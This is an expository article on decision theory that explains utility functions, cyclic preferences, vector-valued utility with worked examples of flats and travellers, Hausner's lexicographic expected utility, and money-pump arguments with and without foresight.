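# Vector-valued utility, cyclic preferences and the ways out of a cycle

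## Preferences, utility functions and cycles

Decision theory describes a person's preferences by comparing options two at a time. Since numbers are easier to work with than a long list of comparisons, economists and philosophers usually look for a *utility function*, a rule that gives each option one number, with higher numbers for preferred options. For a short list of options, a utility function can describe anyone whose preferences form a ranking, but it cannot describe someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These preferences form a *cycle*, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. Some theorists hold that the cycle is a mistake and that the person should give it up. Others think the problem is using a single number, and instead give each option several numbers (a *utility vector*, such as one score for price and one for comfort) or attach numbers to pairs of options.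 Still others look for a sensible way to choose despite the cycle.

### The vocabulary of preference

Preferences can be defined using the relation "at least as good as", judged by the person's own standards. A person *strictly prefers* tea to coffee if she finds tea at least as good as coffee but does not find coffee at least as good as tea. She is *indifferent* between two tins of the same soup if she finds each at least as good as the other. Two options are *incomparable* for her if she finds neither at least as good as the other. For example, someone offered a well-paid job abroad and a modest one near her parents may prefer neither, yet not consider them equally good.

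Preferences are *complete* if any two options can be compared. Someone who can rank any two items on a café menu, or call them tied, has complete preferences over the menu. Preferences are *transitive* if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. A traveller with transitive preferences who finds Amsterdam at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as good as Cardiff, will find Amsterdam at least as good as Cardiff (adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015)).

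How plausible completeness is depends partly on what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, preferences just represent what a person chooses or is disposed to choose. Completeness then follows, because a person facing two options has to end up with something. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may lack such a judgement. It is doubtful, for instance, whether everyone can compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. People also don't always need a full set of judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who must choose between five objects and knows that she prefers the first to all the others. She can leave the other four unranked.

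### When a utility function exists

Suppose the traveller prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff, and Cardiff to Amsterdam. Writing A, B and C for the cities, a utility function u would have to satisfy

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which is impossible, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

So a utility function rules out cycles, but the absence of cycles is not enough to guarantee a utility function. On a finite set of options, one exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* builds the function by counting. U(x) is the number of options in the set that x is at least as good as, including x itself. *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist* (Voorneveld and Weibull, 2016) explains the idea behind this: the better an option is, the larger its set of worse options.

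To check that the count works, suppose first that x is at least as good as y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so U(x) is no lower than U(y). Now suppose x is not at least as good as y. By completeness, y is at least as good as x, so by transitivity y's count includes everything in x's count. It also includes y itself, which x's count leaves out, so U(y) is strictly higher than U(x). So U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Conversely, any preferences that match a set of numbers in this way must be complete and transitive, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive.

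For a traveller who ranks Amsterdam above Bangkok above Cardiff, the counts are 3, 2 and 1. For the traveller with the cycle, each city is at least as good as itself and exactly one other, so the counts are 2, 2 and 2. Equal counts would also fit a traveller who did not care where she went, so they don't show that the cyclic traveller prefers one city to the other in every pair.

Infinite sets need a further condition. According to Voorneveld and Weibull, complete and transitive preferences have a utility function exactly when some countable collection of options is enough to separate every pair in which one option is better than the other. (A countable collection can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so finite sets always meet the condition.) The standard example of preferences that fail the condition is *lexicographic* preferences, which use a second criterion only to break exact ties on the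 first. Someone might compare holidays by hours of sunshine, measured with unlimited precision, and look at the price only when the hours are exactly equal. For each number of hours, a utility function would need a gap between the values of a cheap holiday and an expensive one. The gaps for different hours could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. This is impossible, because there are more possible numbers of hours than fractions. The person's ranking has no utility function even though it contains no cycle, so the lack of a utility function is not by itself evidence of a cycle.

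### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 show only an order, so 100, 2 and 1 would do equally well. This becomes a problem when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of two outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of two outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the 5 is changed to a 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now averages 5 and looks better than the first.

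The remedy, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944, is to ask about *lotteries*, options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. We can offer the traveller with the ordinary ranking a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over Amsterdam and Cardiff, and vary the probabilities until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when Amsterdam's probability is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale with Cardiff at 0 and Amsterdam at 1. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so this lottery's is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, the same as Bangkok's utility. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, and with Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 5, Bangkok would be at 4. But once the two ends are set, everything between them has a definite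 position.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences over lotteries have this form. In the usual modern statement there are four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds at least one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if she finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then she finds L at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N, with suitable probabilities, is exactly as good for her as M.
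- Independence: she finds L at least as good as M exactly when she finds a lottery that gives L with some positive probability, and N otherwise, at least as good as one that gives M with that same probability, and N otherwise.

A person satisfies all four exactly when there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

This theorem assumes transitivity. It shows that a utility function exists if the preferences meet the axioms, though people sometimes cite it as proof that a rational agent must have a utility function and hence cannot have a cycle. The construction of the function begins by picking a best and a worst outcome as the ends of the scale, which is impossible for the cyclic traveller because she has neither. The one-line contradiction above already showed that she does not maximise expected utility, but the claim that she ought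 to needs a separate argument. The best known is the *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her worse off by her own preferences. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* examines how far such arguments can support the axioms.

Someone who doubts completeness can also drop it and keep a theory of preferences over lotteries, but one number per outcome may then not be enough to represent those preferences.

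### Cycles, unnoticeable differences and gaps

Preferences can fail to form a ranking without being cyclic, and treating every such failure as a cycle causes a lot of confusion.

The traveller's preferences are complete, because in every pair of cities she prefers one to the other. But whichever city she books, she prefers another to it.

A coffee drinker who dislikes sugar has 1,000 cups in front of her, numbered from 0 to 999, and each cup contains as many grains of sugar as its number. She cannot taste a difference of one grain, so she is indifferent between cup 0 and cup 1, between cup 1 and cup 2, and so on up to cup 999. Yet she clearly prefers cup 0 to cup 999. Her preferences are therefore not transitive, but they contain no cycle of strict preference. Whenever she strictly prefers one cup to another, the preferred cup has less sugar, so a chain of strict preferences can never lead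 back to its start.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, took up this kind of intransitive indifference because people cannot discriminate perfectly between levels of utility. A simple model keeps one number per option and adds a fixed threshold, the *just-noticeable difference*. The drinker prefers one cup to another exactly when its utility is higher by more than this threshold. Say each grain lowers the utility of a cup by 1 and the threshold is 50. Then she is indifferent between cups 0 and 50, and between cups 50 and 100, but she prefers cup 0 to cup 100. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* treats the standard model of choice as an idealisation in which this threshold is zero. That seems fair, since the coffee drinker has an ordinary underlying scale but discriminates imperfectly along it, and we need not think her irrational.

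In the coffee case strict preference is still transitive, and only indifference is not. Strict preference can also fail to be transitive without forming a cycle, as when someone prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Thresholds can represent this too, if they may differ from pair to pair. On a finite set, such a representation exists exactly when the preferences are *acyclic*, that is, free of cycles of strict preference. If there is no cycle, one can give each option a higher number than any option it is preferred to, and then set each pair's threshold low for strict preference or high for indifference. If there is a cycle, the numbers would have to fall at every step and still return to where they began, which is impossible.

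(Usage varies here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences applies "cyclic" to any loop of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference, and on that wider definition the coffee drinker's preferences are cyclic as well.)

The person with the two job offers differs from both the traveller and the coffee drinker in that her preferences have a gap but may be entirely transitive. No utility function can match them exactly, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked, whereas she neither ranks her two offers nor is indifferent between them. But if her preferences are transitive, the count from the proof above still gives a one-way match, in which a preferred option always gets a higher number but a higher number does not always indicate a preference. The proof needed completeness only to get from "x is not at least as good as y" to "y is at least as good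 as x", and if she strictly prefers y to x, then y is at least as good as x by definition. Transitivity then gives y the higher count, as before.

This matters for a weaker standard of rationality that many decision theorists accept in place of completeness. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, they ask only that a person be able to fill in her missing preferences without violating the other requirements, transitivity in particular (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on decision theory). The job seeker meets this standard because she could adopt the ranking that the counts give her without reversing any preference she already has. The traveller does not, because she has no missing preferences and would have to change her mind about at least one pair of cities to make her preferences transitive.

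Unlike the traveller, the coffee drinker and the job seeker can always find an option in a finite set to which they prefer no other. They can start from any option and keep moving to one they strictly prefer. Because their preferences have no cycle, they never return to an earlier option and must eventually stop. The traveller would keep going around the cycle in their own preferences forever.

### Two senses of escaping a cycle

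It follows that "escaping a cycle" can mean two things. In the first sense, a person escapes if she ends up with preferences that contain no cycle. She might reverse one of the three comparisons, decide that two of the cities are incomparable after all, or discover that she had described the options too crudely and that there were really more than three.

In the second sense, the person keeps her cyclic preferences but avoids being trapped by them. A traveller who prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff and Cardiff to Amsterdam may book Bangkok, go there and not reconsider. *Irrationality and Indecision* (Sandmann 2023) describes an approach that counts a person as irrational if and only if she actually goes back and forth between her top-ranked alternatives. On this approach, the structure of her preferences matters only through its effect on her conduct over a series of choices.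 Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* also concerns conduct. It presents a decision in which causal decision theory, which tells agents to judge an act by what it would bring about, seems to lead its followers into exploitable behaviour and long-run poverty. As a remedy, Gallow recommends a better understanding of when one decision counts as part of a larger one.

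## Giving each option several scores instead of one

Someone choosing a flat usually cares about several things at once, so one way to describe her preferences is to score each flat on each criterion and keep the scores apart. A *utility vector* is a list of numbers for one option, each of which measures how good the option is by one criterion. Suppose a tenant has viewed three flats and scored them from 1 (worst) to 3 (best):

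| Flat | Light | Quiet | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Written as vectors, the flats are A = (3, 2, 1), B = (2, 1, 3) and C = (1, 3, 2).

To work out which flat she prefers, we also need a *comparison rule*, which turns two options' utility vectors into a preference between them. With one number per option, the obvious rule is to prefer the option with the higher number. With several numbers, many rules are possible, and on these nine scores different rules can produce a three-way tie, a ranking, no preference at all or a cycle.

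### Utility vectors and bundles of goods

In economics, a vector often represents a *bundle* of goods. Four apples and two pears make the bundle (4, 2). These numbers are amounts and don't measure how good the bundle is for anyone.

Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, imagines a company president who compares possible results for the coming year by net profit and market share. Each result is a pair of numbers, such as $2 million and 20 per cent. The president may still have an ordinary utility function that gives each pair a single number. Fishburn draws this function as a surface above the plane of profit and share. Pairs where the surface has the same height are equally good for the president.

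Fishburn also proves that one number per bundle is enough if the preferences meet three conditions. First, they are complete and transitive. Second, more of any good is always better. Third, whenever x is better than y and y is better than z, some blend of x and z is better than y and some other blend is worse than y. A blend mixes quantities, so the bundle halfway between (4, 2) and (0, 6) is (2, 4). Some complete and transitive preferences violate the third condition.

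### Four rules for the same three flats

The tenant could compare her utility vectors in any of these ways:

- Adding: she prefers the flat with the higher total. Each flat has a total of 6, so she is indifferent between all three.
- The lexicographic rule, as with sunshine and price: if light comes first and the other criteria only break ties, her ranking is A, B, C.
- Agreement: she finds one flat at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every criterion. In every pair of these flats, each is better than the other in some way, so all three are incomparable.
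- Majority: she prefers the flat that scores higher on most of the criteria. A beats B on light and quiet, B beats C on light and location, and C beats A on quiet and location. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Agreement requires only that options can be ranked from better to worse within each criterion. The resulting order is transitive but not complete, though it still ranks some pairs. For example, a fourth flat with scores (2, 1, 1) would be worse than A. Moosavi Ramezanzadeh and Beresteanu (2025) call this a product order in *Beyond Scalars*.

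The lexicographic rule also requires ranking the criteria by priority, but it satisfies completeness and transitivity. It violates only the continuity axiom, which concerns lotteries.

Majority rule requires no priorities among criteria, but it gives each criterion an equal vote, so the result depends on how we count them. Suppose the tenant splits quiet into quiet by day and quiet by night, and each flat scores the same by day as by night. She still prefers A to B and C to A, but B and C now win on two criteria each, so she no longer prefers either of them to the other. The cycle has disappeared although the flats have not changed. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, proposes that a theory of value should have exactly one dimension for each genuine and distinct way for things to be good. That would rule out arbitrary splitting, but someone still has to decide whether noise at night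 is a distinct way for a flat to be bad.

With the three flats' original scores, the majority relation is complete because every pair has a winner. But it is not transitive, or even acyclic, which is a weaker requirement.

### What adding requires

Adding the scores keeps completeness and transitivity because the total is a utility function, but the scores must be in comparable units. If the tenant had scored location 2, 4 and 6 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the totals would have been 7 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C, and she would have preferred B. Doubling the location scores doesn't affect the other three rules, because none of them compares a location score with a light score.

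One way to get comparable units is to ask a person about trade-offs. *Modelling Preferences* (Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with Thierry, a student who has little money and wants a sports car. He judges fourteen cars by cost, acceleration, pick-up, brakes and roadholding. Euros and seconds can't be added, so an analyst asks him what acceleration time would make a €17,500 car as attractive to him as a €16,500 car with an acceleration time of 29.5 seconds. If he answers 29.2 seconds, the analyst repeats the question with 29.2 in place of 29.5, and so on. Each improvement is worth the same €1,000 to Thierry, so each counts as one unit of utility. In the worked example, he values a cut from 31 to 30 seconds as much as a cut from 28.9 to 28.7.

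This shows that a common unit can come from the person's willingness to trade one criterion against another. It also shows that the raw measurements were not yet utilities, because one second was worth more at one end of the scale than at the other.

Adding also requires what Bouyssou and colleagues call preference independence. If two options have the same score on some criterion, changing that shared score must not affect which of the two the person prefers. (This is different from the independence axiom for lotteries.) Fishburn gives an example in which this fails. Someone ranks her dinners for tonight and tomorrow, from worst to best, as chicken both nights, steak both nights, chicken then steak, and steak then chicken. If tomorrow's dinner is chicken, she prefers steak tonight, but if tomorrow's dinner is steak, she prefers chicken tonight. No sum of a score for tonight and a score for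 tomorrow can match these preferences. But they form a ranking, so the utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe them.

Even independence is sometimes not enough. In another of Fishburn's examples, each option is a pair (x, y) in which x is 1, 2 or 3 and y is 1, 3 or 5, and the person ranks the pairs by the value of xy + x^y. A higher x is always better for her, and so is a higher y, whatever the other number is. Suppose her preferences also matched a sum u(x) + v(y). The pairs (2, 1) and (1, 3) both have the value 4, and the pairs (1, 5) and (3, 1) both have the value 6, so

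u(2) + v(1) = u(1) + v(3)

u(1) + v(5) = u(3) + v(1).

Adding the two equations and cancelling the common terms leaves u(2) + v(5) = u(3) + v(3). She would then have to be indifferent between (2, 5) and (3, 3), but their values are 42 and 36, so she prefers the first. Once again a single utility function, xy + x^y itself, represents her preferences, so there is no cycle. When no sum of separate scores reproduces a preference, it may only mean that the criteria interact.

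### How a majority of criteria produces a cycle

The majority cycle is a version of a voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Muñoz illustrates it with three friends, Alan, Betty and Chico, who must all have the same snack. Alan prefers apples to bananas to cherries, Betty prefers bananas to cherries to apples, and Chico prefers cherries to apples to bananas. Each friend's ranking is consistent, but if they vote on two snacks at a time, apples beat bananas, bananas beat cherries and cherries beat apples, each by two votes to one.

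The three flats have the same structure, except that criteria take the place of voters and the cycle is in one person's preferences. The order is A, B, C by light; B, C, A by location; and C, A, B by quiet.

To see where the cycle comes from, it helps to write down the differences in score for each step:

| Step | Light | Quiet | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| B minus C | +1 | −2 | +1 |
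| C minus A | −2 | +1 | +1 |

Every column adds up to zero, because (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) is zero whatever the scores. On each criterion, the gains around the loop equal the losses. But majority rule ignores size and counts a loss of 2 as one loss and a gain of 1 as one gain, so each criterion is counted as improving twice and getting worse only once. In every row, two criteria improve and one gets worse, so the tenant can go around the loop forever while apparently doing better at every step.

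The same arithmetic gives a test for any rule that depends only on differences in score. Since A − C is the sum of A − B and B − C, strict preference is transitive if the sum of two winning differences always wins. When the tenant compares totals, a difference wins if its entries have a positive sum, and adding two positive sums gives a positive sum. Under agreement, a difference wins if it has no negative entries and at least one positive one, and the sum of two such differences has the same property. Under the lexicographic rule, a difference wins if its first non-zero entry is positive, which is also true of the sum of two such differences. So none of these three rules can produce a cycle, however many options and criteria there are. Majority fails the test because (+1, +1, −2) and (+1, −2, +1) both win, but their sum, (+2, −1, −1), loses on two of the three criteria.

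Majority rule ignores how large the differences between scores are, even when only one person is choosing. If flat A were so bright that it scored 3,000 for light, the tenant would still have to prefer C, because C is slightly quieter and slightly better located. Muñoz, who uses the rule only as an illustration, thinks it would be ridiculous to insist on this verdict. He does mention, in the rule's favour, that adding the scores may be impossible. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. This is a good reason for a committee to count votes, but a much weaker one for the tenant, who can ask herself how much quiet she would give up for more light, as Thierry did with euros and seconds. If she has no answer, it seems more natural to say that the flats are incomparable for her than that she strictly prefers whichever wins on two criteria.

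The majority rule is still useful because it shows that options can form a cycle even when their scores stay the same in every comparison, as the three flats' scores do. The philosopher Larry Temkin has traced the appeal of transitivity to the idea that how good something is depends only on its own features. He thinks transitivity can fail only if an option's value changes with the alternative we compare it to, but the flats are a counterexample. Muñoz concludes that fixed values guarantee transitivity only if we can also order them like numbers on a line.

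A more plausible rule that can produce cycles is the lexicographic rule with a threshold. Suppose the tenant still compares light first, but lets it decide only if the difference is at least 2 points. If the difference is smaller, she chooses the quieter flat. Consider three new flats, which she scores only for light and quiet: D = (3, 1), E = (2, 2) and F = (1, 3). She prefers F to E because F is quieter and only 1 point darker. She prefers E to D for the same reason. But F is 2 points darker than D, so she prefers D to F, which completes the cycle. In terms of the test, the difference (−1, +1) wins, but adding it to itself gives (−2, +2), which loses.

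For the coffee drinker, who could not taste a single grain of sugar, a threshold led only to intransitive indifference. Here there is a second criterion that takes over whenever a difference falls below the threshold, and it turns what would have been indifference into a strict preference. Two criteria are enough for this, whereas majority needs at least three, since a majority of two criteria is both of them. The threshold rule also does take some account of the size of differences, so ignoring size altogether is one way to get a cycle but not the only one. (Bilinear rules, which multiply one option's scores by the other's, can give cycles too.)

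### Rankings that no single number can represent

Without a threshold, the lexicographic rule never produces a cycle, and for the original three flats an ordinary utility function can represent it. We can read each vector as a three-digit number, which gives A a utility of 321, B 213 and C 132. This is the same as adding the scores with weights of 100, 10 and 1. Fishburn shows that lexicographic preferences over any finite set of options can also be represented as a sum.

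The trick works because the smallest difference in light is one whole point, which is worth 100, and the other two criteria together can never make up for that. If the tenant measured light with unlimited precision, there would be no smallest difference, and whatever weight we gave to light, some differences in light would be too small to outweigh the other two criteria.

This rules out fixed weights, and the economist Gérard Debreu ruled out more complicated functions too, in a chapter of the 1954 collection *Decision Processes*. Suppes (1955), reviewing the collection, identified the lexicographic ordering of the plane as the chapter's example of a complete ordering that no numerical function can represent.

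The proof uses the idea from the sunshine-and-price example above and works even if the second criterion has only two levels. Suppose light can take any real value x, the second criterion is whether the flat has a balcony (1) or not (0), and a utility function u represents the tenant's lexicographic preferences.

As before, each level of light x leaves a gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1), and we can pick a fraction in that gap and call it q(x). Next take any brighter level x′. She prefers a flat at this level without a balcony to a flat at level x with one, so

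q(x) < u(x, 1) < u(x′, 0) < q(x′).

On a graph with light on the horizontal axis, each level of light is a vertical line, and each line would need its own fraction. There are more lines than fractions, so u cannot exist.

The problem comes from the first criterion. If light were scored in whole points, we could add half a point for a balcony, and the total would be a utility function.

Preferences can require more than one utility even when a single number describes each option. Fishburn considers someone who ranks the numbers between −1 and 1 by their distance from zero, and breaks ties between a number and its negative by preferring the positive one. Similarly, a traveller might want to arrive as close to noon as possible and, of two times equally far from noon, prefer the earlier. The arrival time describes each of the traveller's options completely, but a utility function would need a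 separate gap between "early" and "late" for every distance from noon, so the same proof as before shows that no single utility function can represent these preferences. A utility vector with one entry for closeness to noon and one for earliness, compared lexicographically, can represent them. Fishburn's company president is the reverse case, since the president's options were pairs of numbers but needed only one utility each.

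Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complains that finance textbooks get this wrong, and cites one that treats completeness and transitivity as sufficient for a utility function. He adds that for some rankings even a vector with countably many entries is not enough. John Chipman had shown in 1960 that every complete and transitive preference has a lexicographic representation if the vectors are allowed to be even longer.

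### Hausner's theorem

Debreu's example is relevant to real tenants even though nobody measures light with unlimited precision. The same difficulty arises with lotteries, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1 even when there are only a few outcomes.

Suppose the tenant scores flats for light and location, in that order, and can enter a draw for a flat. She works out each draw's expected score on each criterion and compares the vectors lexicographically. Let L = (2, 0), M = (1, 1) and N = (1, 0). She prefers L to M, because it is brighter, and M to N, because it is better located. A draw that gives L with probability p, and N otherwise, has the expected vector (1 + p, 0). If p is zero, she is certain to get N, which is worse than M. With any p above zero, even one in a million, the draw's expected score for light is higher than M's, so she prefers the draw. No value of p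 therefore makes the draw as good as M, and the continuity axiom fails. The third condition in Fishburn's theorem about bundles also fails, because every blend of L and N that contains any L is better than M.

The other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still hold. Her preferences are complete, and they are transitive by the test above. They also satisfy independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, only multiplies the difference between their expected vectors by a positive number. The first non-zero entry of that difference therefore keeps its position and sign.

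Melvin Hausner proved the converse in another chapter of *Decision Processes*. He dropped the continuity axiom (often called the Archimedean axiom) and showed that the remaining axioms imply that each lottery has a vector of expected utilities, and that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its vector is lexicographically higher. If there are finitely many outcomes, a finite list of utilities is enough. Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which the list has one entry.

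The entries of the vector in Hausner's theorem come from the person's preferences over lotteries, just as the single number does in the original theorem, so the theorem does not assume that she has any criteria in mind. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation and explains where the order of priority comes from. Given all but one of Hausner's axioms, each interval between a lottery and one she likes less belongs to a class. Roughly, two intervals are in the same class if neither is negligible compared with the other, and each class corresponds to a level of priority.

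According to Suppes, R. M. Thrall weakened the axioms further in the same volume and considered applications to game theory, in which a player maximises the first entry of the vector, then the second, and so on. Fishburn and LaValle extended the theory to cases where the probabilities are not given and must be derived from the person's own preferences. In their version the utilities are finite vectors and the subjective probabilities are matrices instead of single numbers. Rizza studies utility functions whose values come from number systems larger than the real numbers. If such a system contains a positive number ε that is smaller than every positive fraction, we can write the vector (2, 1) as 2 + 1ε, and a difference in the first score will outweigh any ordinary difference in the second. If we accept such numbers, we can still give each option a single number, though it carries the same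 information as the vector.

There is still a case for continuity. Most of us would find it odd if a tenant gave up a much better location for a one-in-a-million chance of a slightly brighter flat. Her second criterion would also hardly ever matter, because two lotteries rarely have exactly the same expected score on the first. A lexicographic rule seems more reasonable when the first criterion is, say, saving lives and the second is money, but even people who say they would never trade a life for money will drive to a cheaper shop, at some tiny risk to themselves and others. This suggests that few people have strictly lexicographic preferences about anything, though it does not show that such preferences would be incoherent.

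Preferences of Hausner's kind contain no cycle. The person may need a list of utilities for each option, but she can still rank any finite menu from best to worst. A longer list cannot represent the traveller's cycle of cities either, because lexicographic comparison is transitive however many entries the vectors have.

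## The money pump argument against cyclic preferences

Suppose the traveller who prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff and Cardiff to Amsterdam holds a ticket to Amsterdam. A dealer offers to swap it for a ticket to Cardiff if she adds £1. She prefers Cardiff, so she pays. The dealer then offers her Bangkok in place of Cardiff for another £1, and she pays again. Finally he offers her Amsterdam in place of Bangkok for a third £1. She accepts, and now has the ticket she started with and £3 less. If her preferences stay the same, he can repeat the three trades.

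According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Ramsey had the basic idea in the 1920s. He pointed out that someone who violated certain axioms of probability and preference would buy a bet that was sure to lose. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes worked out the argument in more detail in 1955. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, opens with an example set in 1955. A dean has three contracts for a job candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the more prestigious post when the salaries differ by $500, but the better-paid one when they differ by $1,000. The candidate pays the dean $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes he has his original offer and is $60 poorer. His preferences follow the threshold rule that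 produced a cycle among flats D, E and F, with salary in place of light and prestige in place of quiet.

The conclusion of the argument is that cyclic preferences are irrational. To reach it, we need to assume that:

- a small payment does not reverse any of the traveller's preferences;
- she accepts every trade that gives her something she prefers;
- she does not look ahead to later offers;
- the final loss is bad by her own standards;
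- being open to such a loss shows that her preferences are irrational.

Most of the literature is about looking ahead and about whether the loss proves anything, but the other premises are not trivial either.

### Payments, trades and losses

The traveller could stop the pump by refusing to pay anything for a swap. But if she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, it would be odd for her not to give up even a penny to get it. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires only that she would accept some loss, perhaps tiny, in something she cares about, which need not be money. The tenant who gave light strict priority would not accept a darker flat to get a better location, but she could accept a better location that was slightly less good than the one she was first offered. The pump can run forever only if she would always give up something more, however much she has already lost. That is less plausible, since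 the traveller may stop when she can no longer afford food, but the argument needs only three trades.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz takes a preference to reflect a judgement about which of two options is worth choosing when only those two are available. So if the traveller had cyclic preferences but declined to act on them, turning down a straight swap of Amsterdam for Cardiff with no further offers to come, she would be acting against her own judgement.

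This account also allows her to choose sensibly from all three cities at once. She may think, for example, that any of them is a reasonable choice from the full menu. Rabinowicz calls a cycle *benign* if it leaves her with a justifiable choice from the whole set, and *vicious* if it doesn't. But the dealer only ever offers her a choice between two tickets, so a benign cycle doesn't protect her.

Whether the £3 is a loss by her own standards seems the easiest question to answer, because she would rather have Amsterdam for nothing than for £3. But AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) briefly mentions a way to dispute even this. She considered each swap an improvement, so she might infer that the three together were an improvement, and that losing £3 was good.

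She now has a longer cycle. She prefers Amsterdam less £3 to Bangkok less £2, Bangkok less £2 to Cardiff less £1, Cardiff less £1 to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Amsterdam less £3. She can't work out from the pump alone which of these four preferences to distrust. The two options in the last one differ only in money, so no competing criteria could have confused her. That seems a good reason to keep it and doubt the others. But this is a further judgement about which preferences deserve trust, and someone comfortable with cycles could refuse to make it.

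### Looking ahead

The dealer's scheme seems to depend on the traveller not knowing which offers will follow. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who foresees the offers can reject one and stop the pump. As Rabinowicz explains, this is a serious objection because anyone can lose money to someone who knows more than they do. The argument can show that something is wrong with the traveller's preferences only if she knows at least as much about the coming offers as the dealer does.

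Suppose she knows that there will be three offers and that the offers will stop if she refuses one. She can then use *backward induction*, which means working out what she would do at the last decision, using that to work out what she would do at the one before, and so on back to the present.

If she reached the third offer, she would hold a ticket to Bangkok and have paid £2. She would accept, because she prefers Amsterdam for a total of £3 to Bangkok for £2. At the second offer, she would hold a ticket to Cardiff and have paid £1. She would refuse, because she knows that accepting Bangkok would lead to Amsterdam for £3, and she would rather have Cardiff for £1. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave her with Cardiff for £1. She prefers this to keeping Amsterdam, so she trades once and stops. She has made an ordinary purchase, paying £1 for a ticket she prefers to her old one.

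Remembering past trades might protect an agent from a money pump, as foreseeing later ones can. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection.

### Pumps that work despite foresight

For some years many philosophers, including Rabinowicz, thought the argument failed against an agent with foresight. In 1997 Rabinowicz found that a small change to the dealer's behaviour makes the pump work again. The dealer now repeats a refused offer at the next stage, whereas in the original scheme he went away when the traveller refused. There are still only three stages, and the traveller still knows the whole plan.

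Her final outcome now depends only on how many times she trades. With no trades she keeps Amsterdam, with one she has Cardiff less £1, with two she has Bangkok less £2, and with three she has Amsterdam less £3. She prefers each of these outcomes to the one before it. At the last stage she will accept whatever he offers, because she prefers the result of one more trade and no further offers follow. At the second stage she knows this, so she sees that refusing would only reduce her final number of trades by one, and she accepts there too. The same reasoning applies at the first stage, where she is choosing between three trades and two. She therefore makes all three trades, knowing where they lead. Rabinowicz proves that this works for a cycle of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the payments never reverse her preferences.

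In backward induction, she decides on the first offer by predicting what she would do after refusing it, assuming she would choose rationally. One might object that this assumes too much. If refusing is irrational, she would have just acted irrationally, and it isn't clear why she should expect to choose well afterwards. If she expected to make certain further mistakes, refusing could be the better move.

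Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, therefore devised a pump that works without this kind of trust. The traveller again starts with Amsterdam and knows all the offers in advance, but the dealer now makes each new offer only if she has refused the one before. He first offers to go away if she pays him £1. If she refuses, he offers her a free swap of Amsterdam for Bangkok. If she refuses that too, he offers her a free swap of Amsterdam for Cardiff. We assume that she prefers Amsterdam minus £1 to Bangkok.

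Starting from the last offer, she reasons as follows:

| Offer | Outcome if she accepts | Outcome if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap Amsterdam for Cardiff | Cardiff | Amsterdam | Accept |
| Second: swap Amsterdam for Bangkok | Bangkok | Cardiff, by way of the third offer | Accept |
| First: pay £1 to end the offers | Amsterdam less £1 | Bangkok, by way of the second offer | Accept |

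So she pays £1 to keep a ticket that she could have kept for nothing by saying no three times.

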